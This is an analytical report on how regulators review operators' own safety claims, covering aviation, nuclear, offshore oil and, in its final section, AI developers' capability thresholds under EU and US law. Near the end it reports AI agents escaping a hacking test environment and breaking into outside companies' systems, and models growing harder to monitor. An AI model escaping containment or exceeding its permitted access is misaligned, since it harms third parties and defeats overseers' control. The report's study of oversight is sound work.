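The strongest argument for delegation is that only the manufacturer has enough people who understand the design to do the work. Certifying an airliner involves thousands of findings, most of them routine. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* cites a 2013 government report, according to which people outside the FAA did more than 90 per cent of certification tasks. If the FAA took them all back, it would have to hire much of the manufacturers' engineering staff or delay new aircraft for years, including ones that are safer than those they would replace.

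Supporters can also point to the safety record. The international panel counted one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years, and only one passenger death on an American airline in more than ten years. Delegation existed throughout that period, so it is hard to argue that it usually leads to disaster. But better engines, better training and the airlines' own reporting systems also existed, so we can't tell from the record how much delegation contributed.

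However, the company can reward or punish the people who make findings about it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised representatives who responded perceived potential undue pressure. AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the international panel also cited "undue pressures", along with the FAA's "limited involvement" in oversight. Some analysts expect manufacturers to be careful anyway, because crashes happen soon after a mistake and investigators can trace the cause. Brookings argues that this did not stop Boeing from cutting corners when it was rushing to compete with Airbus.

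Brookings expects delegation to cause trouble under certain conditions: when a company has reason to withhold information, when the subject is too complex or the agency too short of resources for proper monitoring, and when the company has influence over the agency. The 737 MAX met all of these conditions, while a routine finding about a bracket may meet none. These conditions are a better guide than the share of work an agency delegates, because the FAA could have safely delegated 90 per cent of the findings and still gone wrong by delegating the few that concerned MCAS.

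The international panel took no view on whether delegation is desirable, but it recommended making the process less cumbersome because bureaucracy could stifle communication between company and agency engineers. That is hard to reconcile with demands for more layers of supervision. An FAA engineer who could have telephoned the designers of MCAS might have learned about the 2.5 degrees sooner than one who waited for a document.

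Direct review would not have fully solved the problem. FAA engineers also missed the weak assumption behind the 787's batteries, although they had written a special condition on the subject. Outside reviewers can miss things too, but they are less likely to share the company's interest in a quick answer.

### When the regulator is short of experts

All three methods need capable people inside the regulator. Delegation works only if the agency's staff know enough to recognize which findings are too important to delegate. An independent verifier's reservation helps little if no inspector has time to read it, and a confirmatory calculation needs an engineer who can tell whether a difference from the operator's result matters. According to Brookings, the FAA struggled to keep engineers because manufacturers paid more, and the two FAA employees who reviewed Boeing's analysis of MCAS knew little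 about the underlying systems.

The NRC now has a similar problem. At the May 2026 congressional hearing where Commissioner Crowell described the loss of senior staff, senators asked whether cuts and faster reviews together would lead to "skipped steps", according to FedScoop. In November the House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the agency pay certain career employees more (Keith 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*). Higher pay could help it keep its remaining engineers, but new recruits will need years to gain the experience of those who left.

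#### A narrower role for the Advisory Committee

The presidential order of May 2025 directed the NRC to reduce the Advisory Committee's functions to the minimum the law requires. On 17 November 2026 the agency published a rule to do so. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December.

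At present the NRC must refer every application to renew a reactor's licence to the committee, and NRC's *§ 54.25 Report of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* makes any report public unless it is secret for security reasons. The new rule would end the referral requirement. It would also drop the text that allows the NRC to refer licence amendments, end the committee's review of the agency's safety research every three years, and remove its right to recommend a new regulation and receive an answer within 90 days. The commissioners could still ask for a particular review. The law would still require the committee to advise on proposed safety standards, so it could presumably keep writing letters like the one in July about the accident thresholds.

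There is a reasonable case for some of this. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2023) had already urged the committee to concentrate on novel and safety-significant issues and to combine duplicate meetings. An expert probably finds less in a tenth review of a familiar kind of application than in a first review of a new reactor. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, welcomed the rule in a statement carried in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). However, the commissioners appoint the committee's members, and he has little to gain from publicly disagreeing with them.

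But the NRC estimates the rule's total savings at only $16.1 million before discounting, less than 1 per cent of what it expects from the July proposal on licensing. If that proposal's longer licence renewals also take effect, an old reactor could receive permission to run for four more decades without the committee reviewing the application, unless the commissioners asked it to do so.

The rule also excludes subjects that the NRC calls unrelated or tangential to a plant's safety, including off-site emergency preparedness. Excluding off-site preparedness is hard to reconcile with the agency's safety goals, because the calculated risk to people living near a plant depends partly on how quickly they can leave. The House has passed a bill that would write the order's instruction about the committee into law, but the Senate has not acted on it.

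#### Evidence from reactors that other departments authorised

The Department of Energy and the Department of War (the government's current name for the Department of Defense) can authorise demonstration reactors without an NRC licence. In October 2026 the NRC adopted a rule that lets a company cite such an authorisation when it applies for a commercial licence. Previously the company had to use analysis, testing and experience, or a prototype, to show that a new design's safety features worked. It can now use the authorising department's work to show this, provided it explains how that work meets the NRC's requirements. The text published by the NRC also requires the applicant to address any change in the design, hazards, site or safety assumptions.

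The rule could soon matter a good deal, because developers may want to sell commercial reactors similar to those they build for the military. ExecutiveGov reports that in August the US Army awarded five companies up to $2.2 billion to build and run very small reactors at military bases.

Opponents, among them the Union of Concerned Scientists and New York State's energy research agency, argued that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight. Some of the other departments' data may be secret, and those departments may accept different levels of risk or different ways of containing radioactivity. The NRC answered that nothing in the rule delegates its functions to another agency or lets it skip an independent review. It also added a passage to the final rule clarifying that applicants must still meet all its requirements.

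The NRC's reply settles the legal question, but a practical problem remains. Under the presidential order, NRC reviews of these designs should focus solely on risks from the new commercial use and not revisit risks that the other departments have addressed. A reviewer who follows that instruction may never test an assumption that the Department of Energy accepted for a small demonstration at a remote site. The applicant also has to identify what has changed since then, so the NRC again depends on the company to recognise which changes matter. Boeing misjudged such a change on the 787, when it assumed that battery cells would behave in an aircraft as they had in industrial use.

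Evidence from a working reactor is still much better than a calculation alone, and repeating sound tests would waste the time of a shrinking staff. The best safeguard may be for the NRC to take part earlier. *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews* (Camacho, 2026) describes guidance that allows NRC staff to observe the other departments' safety reviews, ask questions and submit comments. An NRC engineer who has watched the original review will know which assumptions to ask about later, but the agency must be able to spare an experienced one.

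## Whether review by acceptance has made industries safer

British offshore operators have needed accepted safety cases for more than thirty years, and deaths and serious leaks have both become rarer in that time. It is hard to show that this system caused the improvement, because over the same years companies bought better equipment, the workforce shrank, and the rules on what companies had to report changed several times.

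### The British offshore record

Accidents in the British offshore industry killed about 380 people between 1965 and 2000, including 167 in the Piper Alpha disaster. HSE counted eight deaths in the ten years to March 2015, according to the trade site Oil and Gas Advancement, and two in the ten years to 2024, according to *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards* (Moore, 2025), a training company's summary of HSE's latest annual report. But the offshore workforce also fell by about a third between those two reports, from the equivalent of 33,700 full-time workers to about 23,000. Even if the workforce and the danger had stayed the same, two or fewer of the ten deaths would fall in the later decade by chance about one time in 18. The smaller workforce makes this more likely.

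HSE's figures also leave out helicopter flights to and from the platforms, which the Civil Aviation Authority regulates. HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) lists four deaths between 2012 and 2021. A helicopter crash off Shetland in August 2013 killed four more people.

Safety cases are mainly meant to prevent disasters, and no fire on a British installation since 1988 has killed nearly as many people as Piper Alpha. British offshore gas first came ashore in 1967, so the industry had one such disaster in the 25 years before the 1992 regulations. If disasters had continued at that rate, the chance of none in the next 34 years would be e^(−34/25), or about 26 per cent. The absence of another such disaster is therefore weak evidence that the risk fell, although a rate estimated from one event is very uncertain.

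Leaks are frequent enough to track statistically, but the national database of oil and gas releases covers only eight months before the safety case regulations took effect in May 1993. The database, like the regulations, came out of Lord Cullen's inquiry, and HSE's *Hydrocarbon releases system* dates its first reports to 1 October 1992.

HSE classes releases as minor, significant or major. The table combines significant and major releases, using HSE figures from WiredGov's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases down in 2001/2*, Liability Risk and Insurance's *HSE figures on offshore oil and gas leaks* and the 2021 report. The last two rows come from *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026), which contains HSE figures published by OEUK, the industry's trade body.

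| Year | Major or significant releases | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| 1999/2000 | 139 | Oil and gas output near its peak |
| 2001/02 | 113 | |
| 2008/09 | 61 | |
| 2009/10 | 85 | |
| 2010/11 | 73 | |
| 2012 | 47 | Calendar years from here on |
| 2021 | 16 | Excludes spills of substances such as diesel and helicopter fuel |
| 2024 | 27 | Unvalidated; includes those spills |
| 2025 | 19 | Unvalidated; includes those spills |

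The fall in releases is large, but British output also fell, from a peak of 4.5 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 1999 to about 1.6 million in 2012. Major and significant releases per million barrels of daily output were about the same in both years, at 31 and 30, then fell to about 12 in 2021. Output is an imperfect measure of exposure, since an old platform has just as many flanges and valves that can leak when it produces half as much oil. The number of installations fell more slowly than output, so the improvement before 2012 was probably real, though smaller than the fall in raw counts.

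HSE's own rate, which covers releases of every size, was 67 per million barrels of daily output in both 2012 and 2021. A change in reporting partly explains why it did not fall. From 2015, European rules required operators to report some releases that British law did not cover, and these made up 28 of the 91 releases in 2021. Without them, the 2021 rate would have been about 46.

The severity classes are also hard to interpret. The 2025 list classes a release of 6,890 kilograms of gas from the Golden Eagle platform as minor and one of 0.05 kilograms from Magnus as significant. HSE grades releases by their potential to cause a major accident, not by weight alone, but some entries may be wrong. According to OEUK's *Hydrocarbon Releases Statistics*, operators supply the information in the database voluntarily.

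The most careful statistical study of the trend is *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp. They analysed releases from 1995 to 2011 and adjusted for each installation's type, age, location and water depth, and for other factors such as production and oil prices. Releases still fell by more than chance would easily explain, and they attributed this to the efforts of companies and the regulator under the safety case regime. The result rules out some other explanations, such as a shift towards newer platforms. But every installation in the data was already under the regime, so the study cannot show what would have happened without it. Better valves, or lessons companies learned from one another, could also have caused the decline.

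The decline has not been steady either. HSE wanted no more than 60 major and significant releases by 2007/08, but its *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* described a recent increase and noted that operators had been looking for ways to cut costs. In 2018 the regulator warned the industry that its safety performance was stagnating, according to HSE's *Process safety leadership of offshore operators* (2025). Inspectors rated 26 per cent of the subjects they examined as poor or worse in 2021, and 30 per cent in 2024. HSE visits weaker operators more often, so these shares overstate the problem across the industry, but every installation inspected had an accepted safety case.

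### What HSE's evaluations measured

HSE evaluated the new regime before all the safety cases had been submitted. *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) combined two studies by HSE staff with three by researchers from Aberdeen University. The Aberdeen researchers interviewed managers at 16 operators and five owners of drilling rigs. To encourage frank answers, they chose the companies themselves and kept the companies' names from HSE.

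Nine of the 21 companies said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Most of the others credited the Cullen report. Managers said that safety cases had focused attention and spending on the most important risks, although many complained about paperwork. They expected accidents to fall in the long term, but could not separate the effect of the regulations from other changes since Piper Alpha, so the researchers could not say how many accidents the regulations had prevented.

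HSE's staff estimated that safety cases had cut the average worker's risk by about 70 per cent, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. They took the figures from a sample of the operators' own calculations. A company that wants its safety case accepted has a reason to calculate a large reduction, and deaths that happen once in decades are too rare to check the estimate against.

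There is better evidence that the reviews led to physical improvements. HSE accepted all 225 safety cases for existing installations by November 1995, many of them only after operators had committed to major programmes of work. But some of the most tangible improvements followed a separate regulation, issued by the government in 1989, on the valves that shut off pipelines in an emergency. By November 1991, a year before the safety case regulations existed, companies had checked 400 of these valves and moved 150, according to Oil & Gas Journal. A comparison of 1988 with 1995 would wrongly credit safety cases with improvements that came from this prescriptive rule and the shock of the disaster.

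The evaluation put the cost of complying with the safety case regulations at between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. The operators' association put the cost of all the new offshore rules at £5 billion, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Operators Complete Safety Improvements* (1995).

A later HSE study, *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification*, came closer to a comparison. Researchers tried to measure the costs and benefits of independent verifiers against what would have happened if Britain had kept its old certificates of fitness. No installations still operated under those certificates, so they had to assume how the old system would have continued. In 2020 HSE's statutory review of the 2005 regulations recommended keeping them.

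### The argument after Deepwater Horizon

The 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico made this a practical question for the United States. A presidential commission heard evidence about Britain and Norway, and in January 2011 it recommended that the government develop a facility-specific approach similar to the North Sea's safety cases. In the best-known comparison between regimes, the commission reported that from 2004 to 2009 offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both places.

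The fourfold difference in death rates is large, and it is more convincing because some of the same companies work in both regions. But the Gulf had thousands of small, shallow-water platforms unlike those in the North Sea, and the two figures may not cover the same kinds of death. The European figure also includes Norway, where the regulator consents to activities but does not accept safety cases as the British regulator does. So the comparison is better evidence for goal-setting regulation with a well-staffed regulator than for acceptance in particular.

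In *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), Rena Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland who also gave evidence to the commission, argued against adopting safety cases. She objected that the public cannot read British safety cases, that American regulators had too few people to assess safety cases, and that British law tolerates more risk than American law should. The Gulf had 55 to 60 inspectors for 3,500 facilities, about one for every 60. Britain had 332 installations in 2014/15. She also cited a British study that suggested "alarming neglect" of the equipment that keeps North Sea platforms safe.

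Her point about staffing was strong, and supporters of safety cases largely accepted it. The commission wanted companies to pay fees so that the regulator could hire more experts, which Hopkins also considered essential. The objection to secrecy is also sound, but a country could adopt the assessment without the secrecy. The NRC, for example, publishes its reasons for approving a reactor's limits.

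The disagreement over risk depends on which figures one uses. Britain's ceiling for workers, a one in 1,000 chance of death per year, amounts to more than 4 per cent over a 45-year career. American workplace regulators, following a Supreme Court decision of 1980, regard a risk of one in 1,000 over a whole career as significant, so the British ceiling is more than 40 times higher. But the four deaths HSE recorded between 2012 and 2021 imply a career risk of about one in 1,600, which is below the American figure, though adding the helicopter crash of 2013 raises it to about one in 800. Neither estimate includes a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha.

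The campaign magazine Hazards reported that Steinzor also warned of safety documents that companies assemble from generic text. Her example was BP's plan for a spill in the Gulf, which covered walruses even though they do not live there. But BP wrote that plan under American rules, and American officials approved it. The example shows a failure to read a document critically, which can happen under either system.

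Formal cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies must carry out for expensive rules, was another obstacle. Hopkins, who argued for safety cases within those constraints, discussed a count of major offshore accidents, but its compiler thought the numbers far too small to rely on. The compiler also had to decide which accidents to count, and left out a Norwegian platform that sank in 1991 with nobody on board. Analysts can instead ask what share of accidents a regime would have to prevent to cover its cost. BP has put its costs from the Gulf spill at more than $60 billion. If a spill like that happened once in 50 years, a regime that prevented one in ten of them would be worth $120 million a year. The two sides could then debate whether one in ten is believable.

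In 2011 the United States began requiring offshore companies to run safety management systems. It later required outside audits of those systems, but no US regulator has to accept a safety case before work begins.

### Reviews that looked for evidence

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared ways of certifying dangerous systems and reviewed the literature on safety cases. Most of the papers she found gave the author's opinion or explained how to write a safety case, and did not test whether safety cases worked. She did not run a systematic search with a stated method, so she may have missed studies that did test this. But nobody who has replied to her seems to have produced a controlled study.

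Leveson also made a stronger claim, that some industries with safety cases had "experienced much higher accident rates", and gave offshore oil as an example. Wilkinson, in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, a review of her paper, called this a "bold statement". The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because drilling for oil is more dangerous than many other industries whatever the rules. A fairer test would compare offshore oil under different regimes, and the commission's figures on deaths are evidence against her claim. She is more persuasive when she argues that other approaches, such as the much more prescriptive rules for American airlines and reactors, also have good records.

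In 2012 the Health Foundation, a British charity, asked whether hospitals should adopt safety cases. Experts wrote short reviews of the literature and of current practice in six industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* described safety cases as accepted best practice in Britain's safety-critical industries. It expected hospitals to gain clearer thinking about risk, better communication and more visible assumptions. It also warned that a safety case could become a paper exercise, lose touch with daily work or be written by the wrong people. These are sensible judgements by experienced people, but they do not include a measured fall in accidents.

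The Health Foundation then paid for a trial of safety cases in British hospitals, which ran from 2011 to 2016. THIS Institute's *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* draws on interviews with participants and the 13 safety cases that clinical teams wrote. Writing them helped the teams find hazards that people had overlooked. But the work took scarce time and skill, and staff could not fix some of the hazards because the causes lay elsewhere in the organisation. An offshore operator has much more control over its platform and budget, so it can act on more of what it finds. The evaluation is therefore stronger evidence that safety cases reveal hazards than that they reduce harm.

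Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety case researchers at the University of York, also wrote that there was "little empirical evidence" of the benefits safety cases deliver.

### The Nimrod safety case

The most thorough account of how a safety case can fail concerns the Nimrod crash in Afghanistan. On 2 September 2006 the reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked into a compartment and touched a very hot air duct.

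The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he reported that the aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, and that the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000 (London Review of Books, *Normalisation of deviance*). Haddon-Cave found that BAE had presented it as finished while about 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and another 30 per cent were unclassified.

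He traced the failure to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The 30-year record was also poor evidence of safety, because much of it came from before the aircraft was modified. The air force had added the in-flight refuelling equipment in the 1980s, and another change had kept the duct hot for longer periods.

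Because BAE took the Nimrod's safety for granted, it looked for old design documents that would support that conclusion, a process that Haddon-Cave compared to archaeology. It treated missing documents as gaps in the files rather than signs of danger, and assumed that unexamined hazards could wait. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the result as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the task was to show that the aircraft was safe and nobody was assigned to find out where it was not. The ministry relied on BAE and on QinetiQ's endorsement, and according to Haddon-Cave, neither the ministry nor QinetiQ asked enough intelligent questions.

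Boeing's engineers reasoned similarly when they treated the record of industrial battery cells as evidence about the 787's battery. Such reasoning is a risk whenever whoever writes a safety analysis needs a particular answer, as most operators do.

Haddon-Cave made 84 recommendations, and the government accepted nearly all of them. It set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 to regulate military flying independently of the people who run it. Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", so that writers would start from the danger, and he wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. In a later speech, *Zen and safety cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) still listed "prior assumptions of safety" among the old regime's faults, along with routine outsourcing and a lack of input from the people who flew and maintained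 the aircraft.

Leveson proposed a more demanding remedy, in which the authors try to show that the system is unsafe and it is accepted only if they fail. This addresses the cause more directly than a new name does, because an engineer who has to find a way for the aircraft to catch fire will look at the hot duct. But the operator still pays that engineer, and a half-hearted search for faults can look much like a thorough one. An outside reviewer who can refuse the case has more reason to search hard, but the Nimrod had no such reviewer. Nobody seems to have tested whether any of these remedies makes authors find more hazards. A fairly cheap experiment could give two groups of engineers the same design, with known faults hidden in it, and ask one group to show that it is safe and the other to show that it is unsafe.

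### Why nobody has run a controlled comparison

British offshore deaths and serious leaks fell after the 1992 regulations, and the process made some operators find and fix particular faults. Review by a regulator plausibly added something beyond what companies, already frightened, would have done on their own, and the American death rate gives some support to that. But nobody has shown how much review added, or that acceptance works better than approval or well-enforced prescriptive rules.

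The main difficulty is that disasters are rare. A government would need a comparison large enough to produce about 46 disasters under the old rules and 23 under the new to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that the new rules had halved the rate, using the usual statistical standard. At Britain's rate before 1992, 46 disasters would take more than 1,100 years.

Counting leaks avoids that difficulty but creates another, because companies report the leaks themselves and a good safety case regime may lead them to report more. HSE suspected that better reporting explained a surge in minor releases around 2000, which at face value would have suggested that safety was getting worse.

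Governments also tend to change the rules after a disaster and for everyone at once. Accident rates usually fall after an exceptionally bad period even if nobody does anything, and no companies are left under the old rules for comparison. In Britain, HSE could have made a partial comparison by choosing its 61 priority cases by lot within each company, then comparing leaks on those installations with leaks on installations still waiting. This would probably have revealed only a large effect, because the gap was just a year or two. But regulators could plan something similar whenever they extend a regime to an industry with frequent, countable failures, as long as they start recording those failures several years before the rules change.

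## What the law lets regulators do with AI developers' thresholds

An AI developer can release a new model in Europe or the United States even if no regulator has agreed to its capability thresholds. A reactor operator, an aircraft manufacturer or an offshore operator must first get a licence, a certificate or an accepted safety case. As of December 2026, AI laws mostly require developers to write down their thresholds and keep to them. The European Union goes further than the American states because it can test a model itself and have it withdrawn from sale, but it has no express power to reject a threshold.

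### What developers must define in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55 requires the companies to evaluate these models and to assess and reduce the risks, but it sets no thresholds.

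The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains the detail. A company that signs the Code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act, although signing is not conclusive proof. Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Each signatory writes a safety framework containing "systemic risk tiers", which are capability thresholds. It must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Tiers are compulsory for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. For other risks, a signatory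 may use a different criterion if tiers aren't suitable.

The company must also describe the safeguards that each tier requires, justify its view that the tiers keep risk acceptable, and estimate when its models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached. It may go ahead with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment.

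The Code gives no figure for acceptable risk, so European AI developers choose their own criteria, as Norwegian offshore operators do, but without a minimum standard like the one Norway's regulator sets for main safety functions.

Signatories must apply their criteria with a safety margin that allows for improvements in the model after testing, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and people getting around the safeguards. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 50 per cent on a test of hacking skill, and a new model scores 40. The developer knows that its tests have understated a model's ability by up to 8 points, and that later upgrades may add up to 5. Adding the two to the score gives 53, which is above the threshold. Combining them by the square-root method that reactor engineers use for independent instrument errors gives about 49.4, which is below it. Adding is sounder here because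 upgrades usually push the score in one direction, unlike random errors. But the Code prescribes neither method, so a company could defend either.

The score depends on similar choices. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it measured the abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. A model that completes 45 of 100 tasks and refuses 20 scores 65 by that method, which is the cautious one, and 45 if refusals count as failures. Martino Lena objects that companies have to justify their criteria but can decide for themselves what counts as an adequate justification. That is a fair description of the text, although regulators in older industries also have to judge what is adequate without a formula.

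### What the AI Office receives, and when

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gets an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of the company's final internal approval. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission that the model falls into the systemic risk group. A company that met each deadline at the last moment could give the Office about a week with its first framework before the release, whereas the British offshore regulator gets at least six months with the safety case for a new production platform.

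In a second document, the model report, the company explains why it considers a particular model's risks acceptable. The report must include the safety margins, the conditions that would invalidate the justification, the test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. It is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, as long as the company sends a shorter one immediately. The Office may therefore get its first full account of the evidence after people have started using the model.

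Companies must normally update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, and must reassess the framework at least once a year after release. They can change a threshold without prior approval, whereas an American reactor operator would need a licence amendment to make a comparable change. A developer that raises a threshold must explain the change in a log and give the Office the new version of the framework within five business days.

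The public sees less, because companies publish summaries of both documents only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive information.

### The Commission's powers

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91 of the Act, it can demand the documents a provider has drawn up and any other information it needs to check compliance. It could therefore ask why a company did not set a threshold lower. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, the maximum fine for ignoring such a request, or answering it misleadingly, is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

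Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of national representatives. It may do so if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Office could use such an evaluation to check whether a model has passed a threshold that its developer says it has not reached. It could also learn whether a model well below the threshold is already dangerous, which would be strong evidence that the threshold is too high.

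Article 93 covers what the Commission can then request from the provider. It can request steps towards compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU, but this power does not extend to the systemic risk duties in Article 55. For those, the Commission can request safeguards if its own evaluation has produced "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The text does not require an evaluation for this last step, but the step must be necessary and appropriate, and the Commission would probably struggle to defend it in court without evidence of its own.

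None of the three articles lets the Commission reject a threshold as such, but it has indirect ways of getting a similar result. If it concluded that a threshold was so high that the company had not properly assessed or reduced the risk, it could treat that as a breach of Article 55 and impose a fine. It could also keep the model off the market until the company offered something better. Or the company might offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission could make them binding by a formal decision. A promise to withhold any model that scores above a certain level might qualify, and making it binding would come close to the NRC's approval of a reactor limit.

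In all of these cases the Commission has to act first and show that something is wrong. An AI developer has that advantage from the day it releases a model, whereas a reactor operator gets it only after persuading the NRC to license the plant. Taking a popular model off the market would also disrupt many businesses that had done nothing wrong, so the Commission has reason to hesitate when a threshold is doubtful but not plainly dangerous.

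### How the Commission has used its powers

Some developers' frameworks contain a "marginal risk" clause, which lets the company go ahead with a riskier model if competitors have already released comparable ones without adequate safeguards. The AI Office discussed these clauses with the Code's signatories on 17 July, around the time its powers began. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports the Office's view that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

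According to the German site Digital Magazin's account of the report the Office published on 3 August, companies must meet strict requirements on evidence and procedure, and the Office reserves the right to reject a company's evidence in a particular case. CADE's summary doesn't mention a right of rejection, so it is uncertain whether the Office has claimed one. Even if it has, rejecting a company's evidence for an exception would not change the threshold the company set. But the signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in line with the Office's guidance, and a company that relied on its competitors' behaviour alone would now be taking a legal risk.

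The first formal requests for information followed later that month, probably on 24 August, the date Mätzler gives in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday, and Mätzler is more likely to know the date because he is a lawyer who represents model providers. One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

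In the autumn, the Commission began looking into particular incidents. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills had escaped from the test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, relaying Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Commission considered the information the companies had volunteered insufficient and demanded more.

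ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the European Commission sent both companies more questions in early November. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that her officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, which is a problem for any system that depends on developers' reports.

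The scientific panel contributed to the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to list every case in which a model broke out of containment, state whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed in their risk assessments and safety practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers could help the Office question a threshold, because a company that revised its risk assessment after an incident has in effect conceded that the earlier one was inadequate.

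Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official said the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico suggests that this broad reading could lead to the first legal clashes between the Commission and the companies. The dispute matters for thresholds because companies do much of the testing against them before release, when the Commission's authority is least certain.

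By early December the Commission did not appear to have run an evaluation under Article 92 or requested any measure under Article 93. Its most recent steps concern who might do the testing. In October it published *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, a report on scoring outside evaluators for competence and independence. On 27 November it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on evaluators who work inside a developer with access like an employee's (*Call for participants*). Several campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament want it to move faster. Their open letter, summarised by Uuk, calls for the full range of steps, up to fines and removal from the market, and for enough staff and equipment to verify developers' claims.

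### The American state laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The developer still decides what level of capability would make such harm likely.

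Anyone can read the published framework, except for passages the company removes to protect trade secrets or security. If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. No official can reject a threshold, but the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which includes failing to follow the company's own framework. It is easier to catch a company breaking a precise threshold than a vague one, so the law gives developers some reason to be vague.

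New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could then have argued in court that a company's threshold was too high, whatever its framework contained. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

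California added two laws in September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Both changed in the legislature, but both began with concern about who checks AI companies' work. SB 813 would originally have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, giving those developers a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405 began as a plan to make AI auditors enrol with the state. An auditor can tell a company that it has missed its own threshold, but that is different from having the power to decide that the threshold is wrong. Illinois has taken up frontier AI in SB 315, so a developer may have to explain one framework to officials in several states.

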